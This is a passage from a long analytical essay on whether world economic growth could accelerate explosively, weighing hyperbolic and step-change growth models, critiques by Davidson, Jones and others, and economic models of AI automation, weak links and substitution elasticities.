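Adding the modern data makes the estimate more precise but less useful for choosing between the models. If output had not grown before 1700 and had grown 2 percent a year since, a regression over the whole period would still find a positive B, because growth was low when the economy was small and high when it was large. Garfinkel concludes that Kremer's main regressions show only that growth increased. Roodman thinks this goes too far, since Kremer also checked whether his errors were independent, and a sudden jump in growth should leave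 a pattern in the errors. Roodman is right that this check can detect a jump in principle, but the same kind of check counts against his own model, and there are too few reliable figures from before 1700 for it to reveal much.

Hanson's model implies that growth picked up gradually from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no comparable revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. As evidence, *Testing My Growth Model* cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that farming life had early roots, but they would fit a smooth hyperbola equally well, so they do not help to decide between it and Hanson's model.

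### Different economies or one process?

Because the statistics are so weak, much of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Christiano is about which account was more plausible to begin with. Garfinkel thinks that foraging, farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation to cover them. Foragers move camp, so they cannot accumulate much equipment. Farmers can accumulate more, but nearly all their energy comes from plants, which they eat, feed to animals or burn. A waterwheel helps only people working next to it. Coal and electricity removed these limits, and organized research became important at about the same time. He recalls that better machines contributed relatively little to growth in China between 200 and 1800.

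He also gives a deliberately unfair example, in which the world of 10,000 BCE has today's population, on a larger planet if necessary. If ideas get only slightly harder to find, Kremer's theory implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon be innovating much faster than we do. Few people would believe that. Roodman replies that "technology" in such models covers institutions and culture as well as tools, and that a larger population means more societies trying different arrangements. This makes the theory more reasonable but harder to test.

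Christiano accepts that farming may have caused a real jump in the growth rate. If people get food from both foraging and farming, and only the farmed part keeps increasing, the growth rate jumps when farming becomes a large share of the total. He sees no comparable reason for a jump at the industrial revolution. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and law. Christiano argues that their combined effect would be gradual unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answers that they did change within a few centuries of one another, whatever the reason, and that historians have proposed links between them. For example, Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and that growing literacy helped people develop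 them.

The period after 1500 is Christiano's best evidence. Growth rose in several stages over more than four centuries, and three exponentials with sharp breaks fit that badly. Hanson needs a fourth term or a four-century switch, which supports Christiano. Garfinkel replies that a worldwide transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, because new methods spread unevenly, and that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are partly guesses. Both points are fair, but an account that lets a transition take any shape over several centuries predicts very little. Christiano argues that with this much freedom, we know little more than that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon. Garfinkel agrees that the richer account implies more ignorance, but thinks that may be the correct position.

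The historians' strongest evidence is that growth has differed between countries in ways that population cannot explain. The industrial revolution began in Britain, although China had something like thirty times as many people. On the usual view, China made almost no technological progress in the same period, and Garfinkel cites estimates that its income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. A modern example is South Korea, whose growth rate may have been ten times North Korea's for much of their history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and perhaps something similar once held it down everywhere.

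Christiano treats the lead of one region over another as noise. He guesses that Roodman's model, started in the year 1000, would predict the date of the industrial revolution only to within 500 to 1,000 years, so a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China would be unremarkable. The gap therefore doesn't count against the hyperbola as an account of the very long run, but such wide uncertainty also means that the model, when growth was that slow, was almost no help in predicting which century the takeoff would come in. The model's ranges narrow as growth speeds up, but Christiano grants that they are too narrow, because the model treats successive doublings as independent when one slow doubling in fact makes another more likely.

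Whether growth looks smooth or jumpy also depends on how closely one looks. The economic historian Anton Howes, in the same discussion, points out that every invention gives a limited boost. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Growth looks steady when many such boosts come close together. A breakthrough in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. A small sector can therefore progress rapidly for a long time before total output appears to jump.

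### The next step, if there is one

Hanson's jumps are more like a hyperbola than they look. In his CES model, output grew 480-fold during the hunting mode, and growth then became 250 times faster. Output grew 190-fold during the farming mode, and growth then became 140 times faster. A smooth curve through those steps would have a B of about 0.9, higher than Roodman's 0.55. If the steps continued in the same proportions, a mode that doubled output every two weeks would last about nine doublings, or some four months, before a still faster mode replaced it. Roodman notes that continuing the series this way leads back to a singularity. Hanson does not expect the series to be endless, and thinks growth that fast would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

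The one-off account has no such series to extend, but it does not rule out another transition, since the barrier that fell around 1800 may not have been the last. Garfinkel says that if we were fully convinced that growth comes in episodes, two past jumps would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, though the exact figure depends on one's starting assumptions. That is the chance of a jump at any point in the future. Another jump might seem due because the industrial mode has already lasted about as long as the earlier ones when measured in doublings of output. But the farming mode lasted more than six thousand years, and the industrial mode has lasted only a small fraction of that time.

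## Does one tenfold rise in growth make another plausible?

Growth has risen tenfold before, so perhaps it can do so again. This argument for taking growth of 20 or 30 percent a year seriously does not depend on a particular curve. It is a good reply to the claim that such rates are impossible because they are unprecedented, but it gives much less reason to expect them this century. The figure of ten depends on which past rates one compares, and the earlier rises took centuries.

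### The argument from ratios

Davidson uses the argument to answer an obvious objection. No large economy has kept up growth of much more than 10 percent, so a forecast of 30 percent looks absurd. His answer has three steps:

- World growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900.
- Anyone who had expected growth to stay within the range already observed would have been wrong both times it rose tenfold.
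- A rise from 3 to 30 percent would be another step of the same size, so its absence from the record is no reason to rule it out.

The conclusion is modest and includes no date or probability. Davidson also grants that a tenfold rise by 2100 would be faster than any previous one. The last took more than 150 years, even counting from 1750, and fewer than 75 years remain before 2100. He replies that the second rise was already much faster than the first.

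That reply implies that a third tenfold rise should already have happened. On a hyperbola, each tenfold rise in growth takes a tenth as long as the one before. If the second took about 500 years and ended soon after 1900, the third should have taken about 50 years and ended in the 1950s, but growth is still about 3 percent some seventy years later.

The middle figure also depends on which years are averaged. In Davidson's data the world economy did not grow between 1200 and 1400, so the growth that followed started from a low base. If output was flat for those two centuries and then grew 0.3 percent a year for the next century, growth averaged 0.1 percent a year over all three, and modern growth is thirty times that rate.

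### Jones's objection

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's study, accepts that growth sped up a great deal in the nineteenth century but objects to measuring the change as a ratio. (He is not the Jones who wrote *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*) The earlier rate was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can give almost any answer. The table shows the ratio for different earlier rates if growth is now 3 percent.

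| Earlier rate | Rise as a ratio | Growth if the ratio repeats | Rise in percentage points | Growth if the rise in points repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10-fold | 30% | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30-fold | 90% | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100-fold | 300% | 2.97 | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 3 | 6% |

Nobody would say that history gives a precedent for infinite growth. Jones concludes that the record robustly shows a rise in growth of about three percentage points, and nothing like a rise of nearly thirty.

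Davidson agrees that the ratio is sensitive and says this makes him less inclined to rely on it. But he proposes to limit the problem by requiring that the earlier rate be one that societies sustained for several consecutive doublings of output. This excludes a rate of zero, at which output never doubles.

The rule keeps the ratio finite but does not set it at ten. At 0.3 percent a year, output takes 231 years to double, so it would have doubled less than twice between 1400 and 1800. The average growth rate over the twelve thousand years before 1800, 0.04 to 0.07 percent a year, easily meets the rule. Today's growth is roughly 40 to 75 times that average, and another rise by the same multiple would bring it to 130 to 225 percent a year. Growth in income per person would have to account for nearly all of any 20 percent growth in output, but no rate of growth in income per person before 1800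 meets the rule, because in De Long's estimates it took those twelve thousand years to double once.

The choice between ratios and percentage points also greatly affects forecasts. Davidson's growth multiplier model, a simple alternative to Roodman's model, splits history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold and records the ratio between growth in each period and growth in the next. It then projects from today's actual growth by drawing at random from those ratios, with more weight on recent ones. The model's median date for growth above 30 percent is 2093, with a 10 percent chance by 2036 and about a 15 percent chance that such growth never comes. He notes that recording differences instead of ratios would put explosive growth much later.

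Output has doubled about 15 times since 5000 BCE, and Davidson finds that the growth rate rose by about 40 percent per doubling on average. If that pattern continued, a rough calculation suggests the rate would take about 60 years to rise from 3 to 20 percent. But the rate also rose by about 3 percentage points in total over those 15 doublings, or 0.2 points per doubling. If it kept rising by 0.2 points per doubling, going from 3 to 20 percent would take about 650 years.

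Ratios fit the distant past better than differences do, though. If growth had gained 0.2 percentage points with every doubling of output, it would have been about 1 percent by the year 1, when the true rate was below 0.1 percent. But neither measure describes the past fifty years, in which output grew fivefold and growth did not rise.

### What 25 years at 30 percent would involve

Jones also argues that 30 percent growth is different in kind from 3 percent. At 30 percent, income would be about 700 times higher after 25 years, which he rounds to 1,000. American income is now about 100 times the minimum a person needs to survive. So those 25 years would have to bring ten times as much progress as all of history, which includes the invention of aeroplanes, skyscrapers and open-heart surgery.

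Davidson replies that most early progress went into feeding more people rather than raising incomes, so income understates what past inventors achieved. Jones concedes that he may have overstated the comparison. The comparison also depends on counting in dollars. A 700-fold rise is about nine and a half doublings and a 100-fold rise about six and a half, so by that measure the 25 years would bring roughly one and a half times all past progress in living standards. At 20 percent growth, the two ways of counting give nearly the same result, because income would rise 95-fold and a single generation would repeat the entire rise from bare survival to present-day American living standards.

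Jones cares more about how long the growth lasts than about the exact comparison. A century at 30 percent would multiply income 250 billion times, which he regards as practically a singularity. He finds a limited spell, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agrees that the case weakens as the period lengthens. He prefers to describe ten years at 30 percent as a repeat of the past hundred years' progress. That is nearly right, because output would rise almost 14-fold, as it does in about 90 years at 3 percent.

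The need to replace what already exists is another obstacle. The change from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and it left stables and coach drivers without work. Jones argues that doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment throughout the economy. His example is a hypersonic underground railway that crosses the United States in a minute. Even with a working design, builders would have to dig the tunnel, and airlines would have to scrap their aeroplanes.

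Airlines and pilots would also try to stop it. Jones points out that governments already struggle to manage displaced workers at ordinary rates of change. Most people live in countries that have not managed to deploy existing technology, and they consume 5 to 20 times less than people at the frontier, or even 100 times less.

Davidson offers a route to rapid growth that he thinks needs little new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world income averages about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 percent. Jones answers that this is catch-up growth, and that poor countries lag mainly because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Another weakness is that millionaires spend much of their money on well-placed land and other people's time, and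 neither becomes more plentiful when everyone is rich. Davidson's route therefore works only if machines can do the work of the extra staff.

Davidson has the better argument about political resistance. If fast growth were technically possible, one willing region would be enough to bring it about. A region producing 1 percent of world output and growing 30 percent a year would overtake the rest of the world, growing at 3 percent, in about 20 years. Resistance could delay explosive growth considerably, but it would have to hold everywhere to prevent that growth. Jones puts at least as much weight on bottlenecks, the slowly improving tasks that limit the whole economy, as on resistance.

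### The economist of 1600

Davidson answers the ratio objection with an imagined conversation between two economists in 1600. The first says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so nobody should dismiss a further rise to 3 percent. The second replies that the ratio is sensitive to ancient figures and that history shows a rise of only 0.3 percentage points. The second also calls 3 percent growth crazy, because the economy would double in about 25 years and make centuries of progress in a decade. The second economist argues much as Jones does, and was wrong to dismiss 3 percent growth.

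The example depends heavily on its date. An economist in the year 400 who expected the next tenfold rise would have waited a thousand years for it. One in 1910, who had just seen growth pass 3 percent, would still be waiting for 30 percent more than a century later. A forecast for 2100 covers about 75 years. Even in 1600, a sceptic who denied only that growth would reach 3 percent within that time would have been right, because it took more than two centuries longer.

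Davidson provided a stricter test by fitting Roodman's model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 1600, roughly what an economist of 1600 could have used with modern data and methods. The median date for 30 percent growth was 2951. The estimate of B was 0.18, and on a smooth curve with that value growth takes about 170 years to rise from 3 to 30 percent. That puts 3 percent growth around 2780, nearly nine centuries too late, although the economist would have been right that growth could rise tenfold. The result is also unstable, since starting the data in 5000 BCE raises the estimate of B to 0.50.

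People before 1600 also had some direct evidence for faster growth. As Davidson acknowledges, they had seen populations grow quickly after plagues or on newly settled land, which might have suggested that 3 percent was possible. He thinks the growth of mouse populations could be similar evidence today. The parallel is weak because mice multiply by copying themselves, which can be fast when food is plentiful. For income per person to grow 20 percent a year for long, people or machines would have to invent new things at that pace.

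The example does achieve its limited purpose. It shows that the second economist's reasons, that 3 percent growth lay outside the record and was hard to imagine, were not good enough.

### Curves that agree about the past

Projecting beyond the observed range is risky even when a curve fits well, because other curves may fit just as well and then go somewhere else. Suppose growth follows the hyperbolic equation with a brake added:

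g = s·y^B·(1 − y/M)

where M is the largest output the economy can ever reach. While output is below 1 percent of M, the brake lowers the growth rate by less than a hundredth of its value. Historical figures with errors of 75 percent could never reveal so small an effect. With B at 0.55, growth peaks when output reaches about 35 percent of M, and then falls towards zero. The peak might be 5 percent or 500 percent, depending on M, and data from the early stretch cannot show which.

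The 1960 population formula fitted nearly two thousand years of data and then failed. Kremer's two models pose the same difficulty, because they behave similarly until people become rich enough to have fewer children. After that, only the simpler model grows toward infinity.

Davidson tested how much the forecast depends on the period of history used. The table gives each model's median date for growth above 30 percent.

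| Data used | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| From 1000 CE | 2091 | 2082 |
| From 1300 CE | 2098 | 2089 |
| From 1600 CE | 2171 | 2117 |
| From 1800 CE | 2213 | 2302 |

He cautions that Roodman's model fits the last three series poorly and that small changes could move its dates by decades. All the series eventually lead to explosive growth, but this agreement is weak evidence, because any series that ends with higher growth than it started with gives that result. The 170-year range is a better guide to how much we can learn from the data.

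An extrapolation deserves more trust when someone understands what produced the trend. Roodman makes this point by comparing his equation with an early forecast of the coronavirus epidemic in the United States. Its makers fitted a hump-shaped curve from Wuhan and Italy to American data, without modelling how people infect one another. He argues that his own equation is less naive because it is a special case of standard models in which people invest part of output in the inputs to production. The usual versions of these models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output.

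This is a fair defence of the curve as a description of past growth. It supports the projection only if extra output still produces the same inputs as before, but extra output has not produced more people since the demographic transition.

### Must a model that predicts infinite output be false?

The economist Robert Solow once said that it is one thing to claim a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and quite another to claim it will do so "before Christmas". A hyperbolic model makes the second kind of claim, because it predicts infinite output by a particular date. One objection is that since infinite output is impossible, nobody should believe the model's other predictions.

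Davidson replies that scientists often use theories that hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well for objects moving much more slowly than light but badly for faster ones. Finite resources are also a specific reason to expect the feedback between output and technology to fail eventually, but the feedback might produce very fast growth before then.

Roodman's numerical example shows where the infinity comes from. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over the first generation, people invest enough of that output to add one unit to every input. In each later generation, they add an amount proportional to yearly output at the start of that generation. Doubling every input quadruples output, so output is the square of the common input level. Over two generations, inputs rise from 1 to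 2 to 6, and yearly output rises from 1 to 4 to 36. Over the next two, yearly output rises to 1,764 and then to about 3.3 million.

If a generation lasts 25 years, annual growth averages 5.7 percent in the first round, then about 9, 17 and 35 percent in the next three. Output becomes enormous but stays finite because the feedback acts in a few large steps, whereas hyperbolic growth reaches infinity through endlessly many small ones.

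So the impossible ending does not refute the model's earlier predictions. But the model has less support than Newton's mechanics. Physicists have tested his mechanics over a huge range of speeds, and they can use relativity to calculate the error at each one. At 1 percent of the speed of light, it is about one part in 20,000. Economists have never observed sustained world growth above a few percent a year, and they have no better theory to show where the hyperbola stops working. It may already have stopped, since growth peaked at about 5 percent in the 1960s.

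### The argument from ignorance

Davidson argues that someone who distrusts all these models should be open-minded about future growth rather than expect it to stay as it is. If we do not know why growth rose over the past ten thousand years, or why frontier growth has been steady since about 1900, we cannot be sure that growth will stay steady rather than rise again. He calls this the ignorance story. Ruling out explosive growth would mean rejecting every theory that allows it, which takes knowledge that an agnostic does not claim to have.

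He applies the same reasoning to the view that growth comes in jumps. Anyone who holds that view but expects no more jumps has to explain why they have ended. They can't just say that they are unable to picture the next one, because people in 1600 could hardly have pictured a factory economy.

The argument works against certainty in either direction. Ignorance is no better a reason to expect 20 percent growth than 6 percent or zero, and Davidson puts more weight on the explanation based on population and ideas. We also can't derive a probability from ignorance without a further assumption. Suppose that tenfold rises arrive at random at a constant average rate. There have been two since 5000 BCE. If the rate is constant per year, two in about 7,000 years implies a 2 percent chance of another by 2100. If it is constant per doubling of output, the chance is about one in three, because the two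 rises came in about 15 doublings and output will double about three more times by 2100 at 3 percent growth.

Neither number is credible, because both rest on only two events with doubtful dates. They differ only because one measures the evidence in years and the other in doublings.

### Years or doublings

The same choice determines how much the recent pause should count. Davidson compares it with earlier periods in which growth failed to accelerate.

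| Period | Length | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE to 1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7-fold |
| World, 1200 to 1400 | 200 years | none |
| World, 1970 to 2020 | 50 years | 5.4-fold |
| Frontier countries, since about 1900 | about 120 years | 10- to 15-fold |

The present pause in acceleration is the shortest of the world's three when measured in years, but easily the longest when measured in doublings. It has lasted nearly two and a half doublings, compared with less than one in the first period and none in the second. At the frontier, it has lasted more than three. Davidson thinks both measures matter, because plagues and the reigns of bad rulers last about as long in a large economy as in a small one. He takes the comparison as weak evidence that something systematic, rather than bad luck, stopped the acceleration.

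The pause in acceleration is stronger evidence against the hyperbola than its length in years suggests. In the theory behind the curve, growth depends on the size of the economy, so both the acceleration and the pause should be measured in doublings of output rather than years. With Roodman's value of B, the growth rate should rise tenfold each time output rises about 65-fold, which takes six doublings. Output has doubled about five times since growth first passed 3 percent, and growth is still about 3 percent.

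Years are the better unit for someone who thinks growth depends on events outside the economy, such as wars or changes of government. On that view, the pause is too brief to be strong evidence, but the tenfold rises are also very rare, so another one this century is unlikely.

### Growth cannot stay at 2 percent forever

Steady growth would also be hard to sustain indefinitely. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing 2 percent a year would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Nobody could travel beyond our galaxy in that time without going faster than light, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

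Some readers objected that value need not depend on the amount of matter, since people might keep inventing better experiences. Karnofsky answers in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately generous case. Suppose the best second of a person's life were worth as much as the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. By his figures, 2 percent growth would reach that total in 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but with the correct number, the total would be reached only a little over a century earlier. For growth to continue at 2 percent for another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become some 20 billion times better.

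Karnofsky accepts that such an economy is conceivable, and he does not offer this as a proof. But he argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old gives little reason to expect ten thousand more years of the same. His argument is convincing, and it removes any presumption that steady growth is permanent.

The limits on growth do not favour an explosion over the alternatives. Karnofsky says present growth could fade, speed up until it meets the limits, or end in a catastrophe that destroys the economy. The limits would permit a long boom, since an economy growing 20 percent a year would take almost 900 years to reach them. They would also permit growth to decline too slowly for anyone alive today to notice. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending before 2100, whether in explosion, stagnation or collapse, would be less than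 1 percent.

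## Could AI restart the acceleration?

The old feedback loop broke when higher output stopped producing more people. Machines that could do the work of people would restore it, because higher output would pay for more machines. Most researchers who still take explosive growth seriously do so for this reason. Economists on both sides largely accept that growth could explode if machines did every essential task. They disagree about how close machines will come to that, and about what happens if a few tasks still need people.

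### AI systems in place of people

A country that grows richer can buy more machines, but it can't expand its workforce the same way. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu says this is why electricity, modern chemistry and computers never sped up growth. They took over particular jobs but could not replace workers in general. AI that could replace them would again let a country turn extra output into extra labour. If some of the AI systems did research, the increasing returns behind the old loop would apply again.

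Very fast growth might not even need the research. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology stands still and firms build AI workers much as they build factories. They calculate that output grows more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society invests. They assume that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and at 2023 prices they put the cost of that much computing at about $15,000. Investing 20 percent of output would then be enough, and Western countries have often invested that much.

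The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as assumed, society would have to invest all its output. If 30 percent of the equipment wears out each year, the required investment doubles to 40 percent of output. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, but cheaper chips would help in all these cases. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI could not speed up research, because an economy that only makes more of the same things may not make each person much richer.

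### How much machines would have to do

Machines already do part of the work in both production and research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out how large that part must be for growth to accelerate. (The Joneses are Benjamin, who objected to measuring growth by ratios, and Chad, who wrote *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*) A simplified version of their model is

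Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

where K is capital, including computers, and the numbers of workers, L, and researchers, S, stay fixed. The exponents α and β measure how much of the work machines do in production and in research. As before, φ is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Capital therefore grows roughly 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Replacing K with A^(1/(1−α)) in the second equation gives

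growth rate of technology ∝ A^(β/(1−α) − (1−φ))

so growth accelerates if

β/(1−α) > 1 − φ

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected a wrong step in the published proof, but the condition holds. The table applies the condition with φ = −2, close to what Bloom and colleagues' evidence implies, so the right-hand side is 3.

| Case | α | β | β/(1−α) | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
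| Roughly today's capital share in both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Machines do all research | 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | No |
| Three quarters of both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | At the threshold |
| Machines do most production | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
| Machines do most of both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |

If capital's share were the same in production (α) and research (β), it would have to rise from about 0.4 to more than 0.75 for growth to accelerate. A higher share in production can make up for a lower one in research, so if β stayed at 0.4, growth would accelerate once α passed about 0.87. If ideas were easier to find, the threshold for equal shares would be lower, at 0.5 if φ were 0 and a third if φ were 0.5. But capital's current share of about 0.4 is already above a third, so if φ were 0.5, growth should already be accelerating, which it isn't.

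In this model, automating research alone does not restart the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of growth models that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating only research might not. If machines do all the research, then for growth to accelerate again, output has to rise by at least 0.68 percent for each 1 percent increase in the inputs that investment can expand. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this threshold easy to meet once AI can also replace workers in production. Kremer's model has the same threshold when φ is −2.1, because machines have taken the place of people in his equations.

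### Nordhaus's condition

The condition above assumes that enough extra capital can always make up for a fixed number of workers. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1. Nordhaus shows that the result depends heavily on this elasticity. He divides inputs into rapidly improving information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, which he represents as slowly growing labour.

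- If the elasticity is below 1, information becomes so cheap that its share of income falls towards zero. Growth slows to the growth rate of labour, and output per person stagnates.
- If it is exactly 1, the shares stay constant and so, eventually, does growth.
- If it is above 1, information's share rises towards 100 percent. Output becomes proportional to the amount of information capital multiplied by its productivity. Each unit of capital then pays for new capital at a rate that rises with productivity, so growth increases without limit.

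In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, labour is fixed and information capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also grow extremely fast, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Unbounded growth requires substitution in production, so that information can replace the scarce inputs needed to make more information capital. Easy substitution by consumers would not be enough. If people switched to digital goods whenever these became cheaper, overall growth would approach the digital sector's growth rate but not exceed it.

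Nordhaus's model keeps the roles of capital and labour fixed. In practice, engineers keep finding new tasks for machines, so capital can replace labour over decades even where it cannot do so within a year. Given his result, slow growth is likely if computers only get better at what they already do, but the result is a weaker guide to growth if they take over new kinds of work.

### What becomes cheap stops mattering

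Aghion and colleagues treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. When machines get much better at some tasks, the prices of those tasks fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The tasks that improve slowly take up an increasing share of the economy and determine how fast it grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

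Farming is the standard example of how a sector can become very productive yet add little to overall growth. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Agriculture once made up about half of output in rich countries but now makes up a couple of percent, so even a vastly better harvester would barely affect the total.

Computing has followed a similar course since 2000. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones also observes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).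 American growth stayed near 2 percent a year over that period.

Benjamin Jones points out that once a task is automated, adding more machines doesn't always get more of it done. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a thousand more of them will not get a passenger across town sooner and may cause a traffic jam. To shorten the trip, someone would have to invent a faster way to travel. Research has similar limits. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to decide between its theories, it would have to wait while people or robots built one.

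Automation can therefore continue for a long time without speeding up growth. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Workers move into the tasks that are left, growth settles at a steady rate, and labour still earns about two thirds of income even when machines do almost everything. Clancy gives a simpler example in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks a year, freeing 1 percent of researchers to help with the others. But discoveries also get harder, so each remaining task takes 1 percent more work every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent.

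Even complete automation might not remove every bottleneck. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics limit what share of its heat a power station can turn into electricity. The easy discoveries might also be gone. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI could make researchers better at finding ideas without increasing the number left to find.

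### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links and try to measure their effect. They estimate that since 1950 machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, American productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower. Most of the gains came from moving work to machines that were improving quickly, rather than from improving the machines already in use.

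The measurement is shaky, as the researchers partly acknowledge. No one has records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so they had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks and estimate how far each had been automated. It estimated that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

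For the future they consider three possibilities. Growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in income per person eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. In their main case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth then depends on a measure of feedback, Φ, that combines the returns to research, the effect of ideas on machines and capital's share of income. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at the rate n, growth settles at

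Φ·n/(1−Φ)

The record of American private business implies a Φ of 0.95, and with that value, population growth of 1 percent a year eventually produces economic growth of 19 percent a year. This is one of the few models in which growth near 20 percent could last, but Φ would have to lie between about 0.952 and 0.962 to give 20 to 25 percent. A Φ of 0.9 gives only 9 percent, and anything above 1 gives an explosion. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry, Φ would be about 2. The result also depends on population growth, and halving one would halve the other. Since the economy approaches its final rate extremely slowly, the model offers little support for a forecast about this century.

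In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. He notes that although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What partial automation could add

A permanent bottleneck rules out infinite output, but output may still rise a great deal first. Suppose that people must do a fraction f of all tasks, that machines supply the rest in unlimited quantities, and that spending was originally equal across tasks. With an elasticity of σ between tasks, output rises by a factor of

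(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

if displaced workers stay idle. If they and all other freed inputs move into the remaining tasks, it rises by

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti find small effects and Erdil and Besiroglu find enormous ones, partly because each pair uses a different version of the idle-worker formula.

| Tasks that machines do | Elasticity | Rise in output if freed inputs stay idle | Rise if they move |
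|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 0.3 | 7.2-fold | 720-fold |

In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI does all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu's example is the hundredfold rise in output, enough for 25 years of growth at 20 percent a year. A 27-fold rise would be enough for 18 years, if automation happened that quickly.

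*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human checking of machines' work the ultimate weak link. It argues that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent left to human oversight would prevent a singularity. That may be so, but according to the last row of the table, output could rise several hundredfold before this bottleneck stopped it.

The larger figures are upper limits because they assume that machines can do unlimited work and that everyone can retrain. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if machines supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most about tenfold. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could do the work of at most about 100 million people, far fewer than the actual workforce.

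### Estimates of substitution

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in the United States, and a 2021 estimate of 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for tasks, because firms also give machines new work when they are cheap, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an earlier study with a range of 0.45 to 0.87. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that treating AI as a perfect substitute for labour requires an elasticity far above existing estimates.

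All these figures are below 1, so by Nordhaus's test information will eventually stop mattering unless machines keep taking over new tasks. But economists estimated them from data on machines that could do only some of the work, so while they are a reasonable guide to partial automation, they are a poor guide to AI that can do a whole job. They also don't measure whether computing power can replace researchers, who could be easier or harder to replace than workers in general.

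Studies of automating research are more favourable to explosive growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research fields that improve one another's tools, while higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. In the table's case where machines do all research, growth still doesn't accelerate. The results differ mainly because software has been improving much faster than the economy's technology as a whole.

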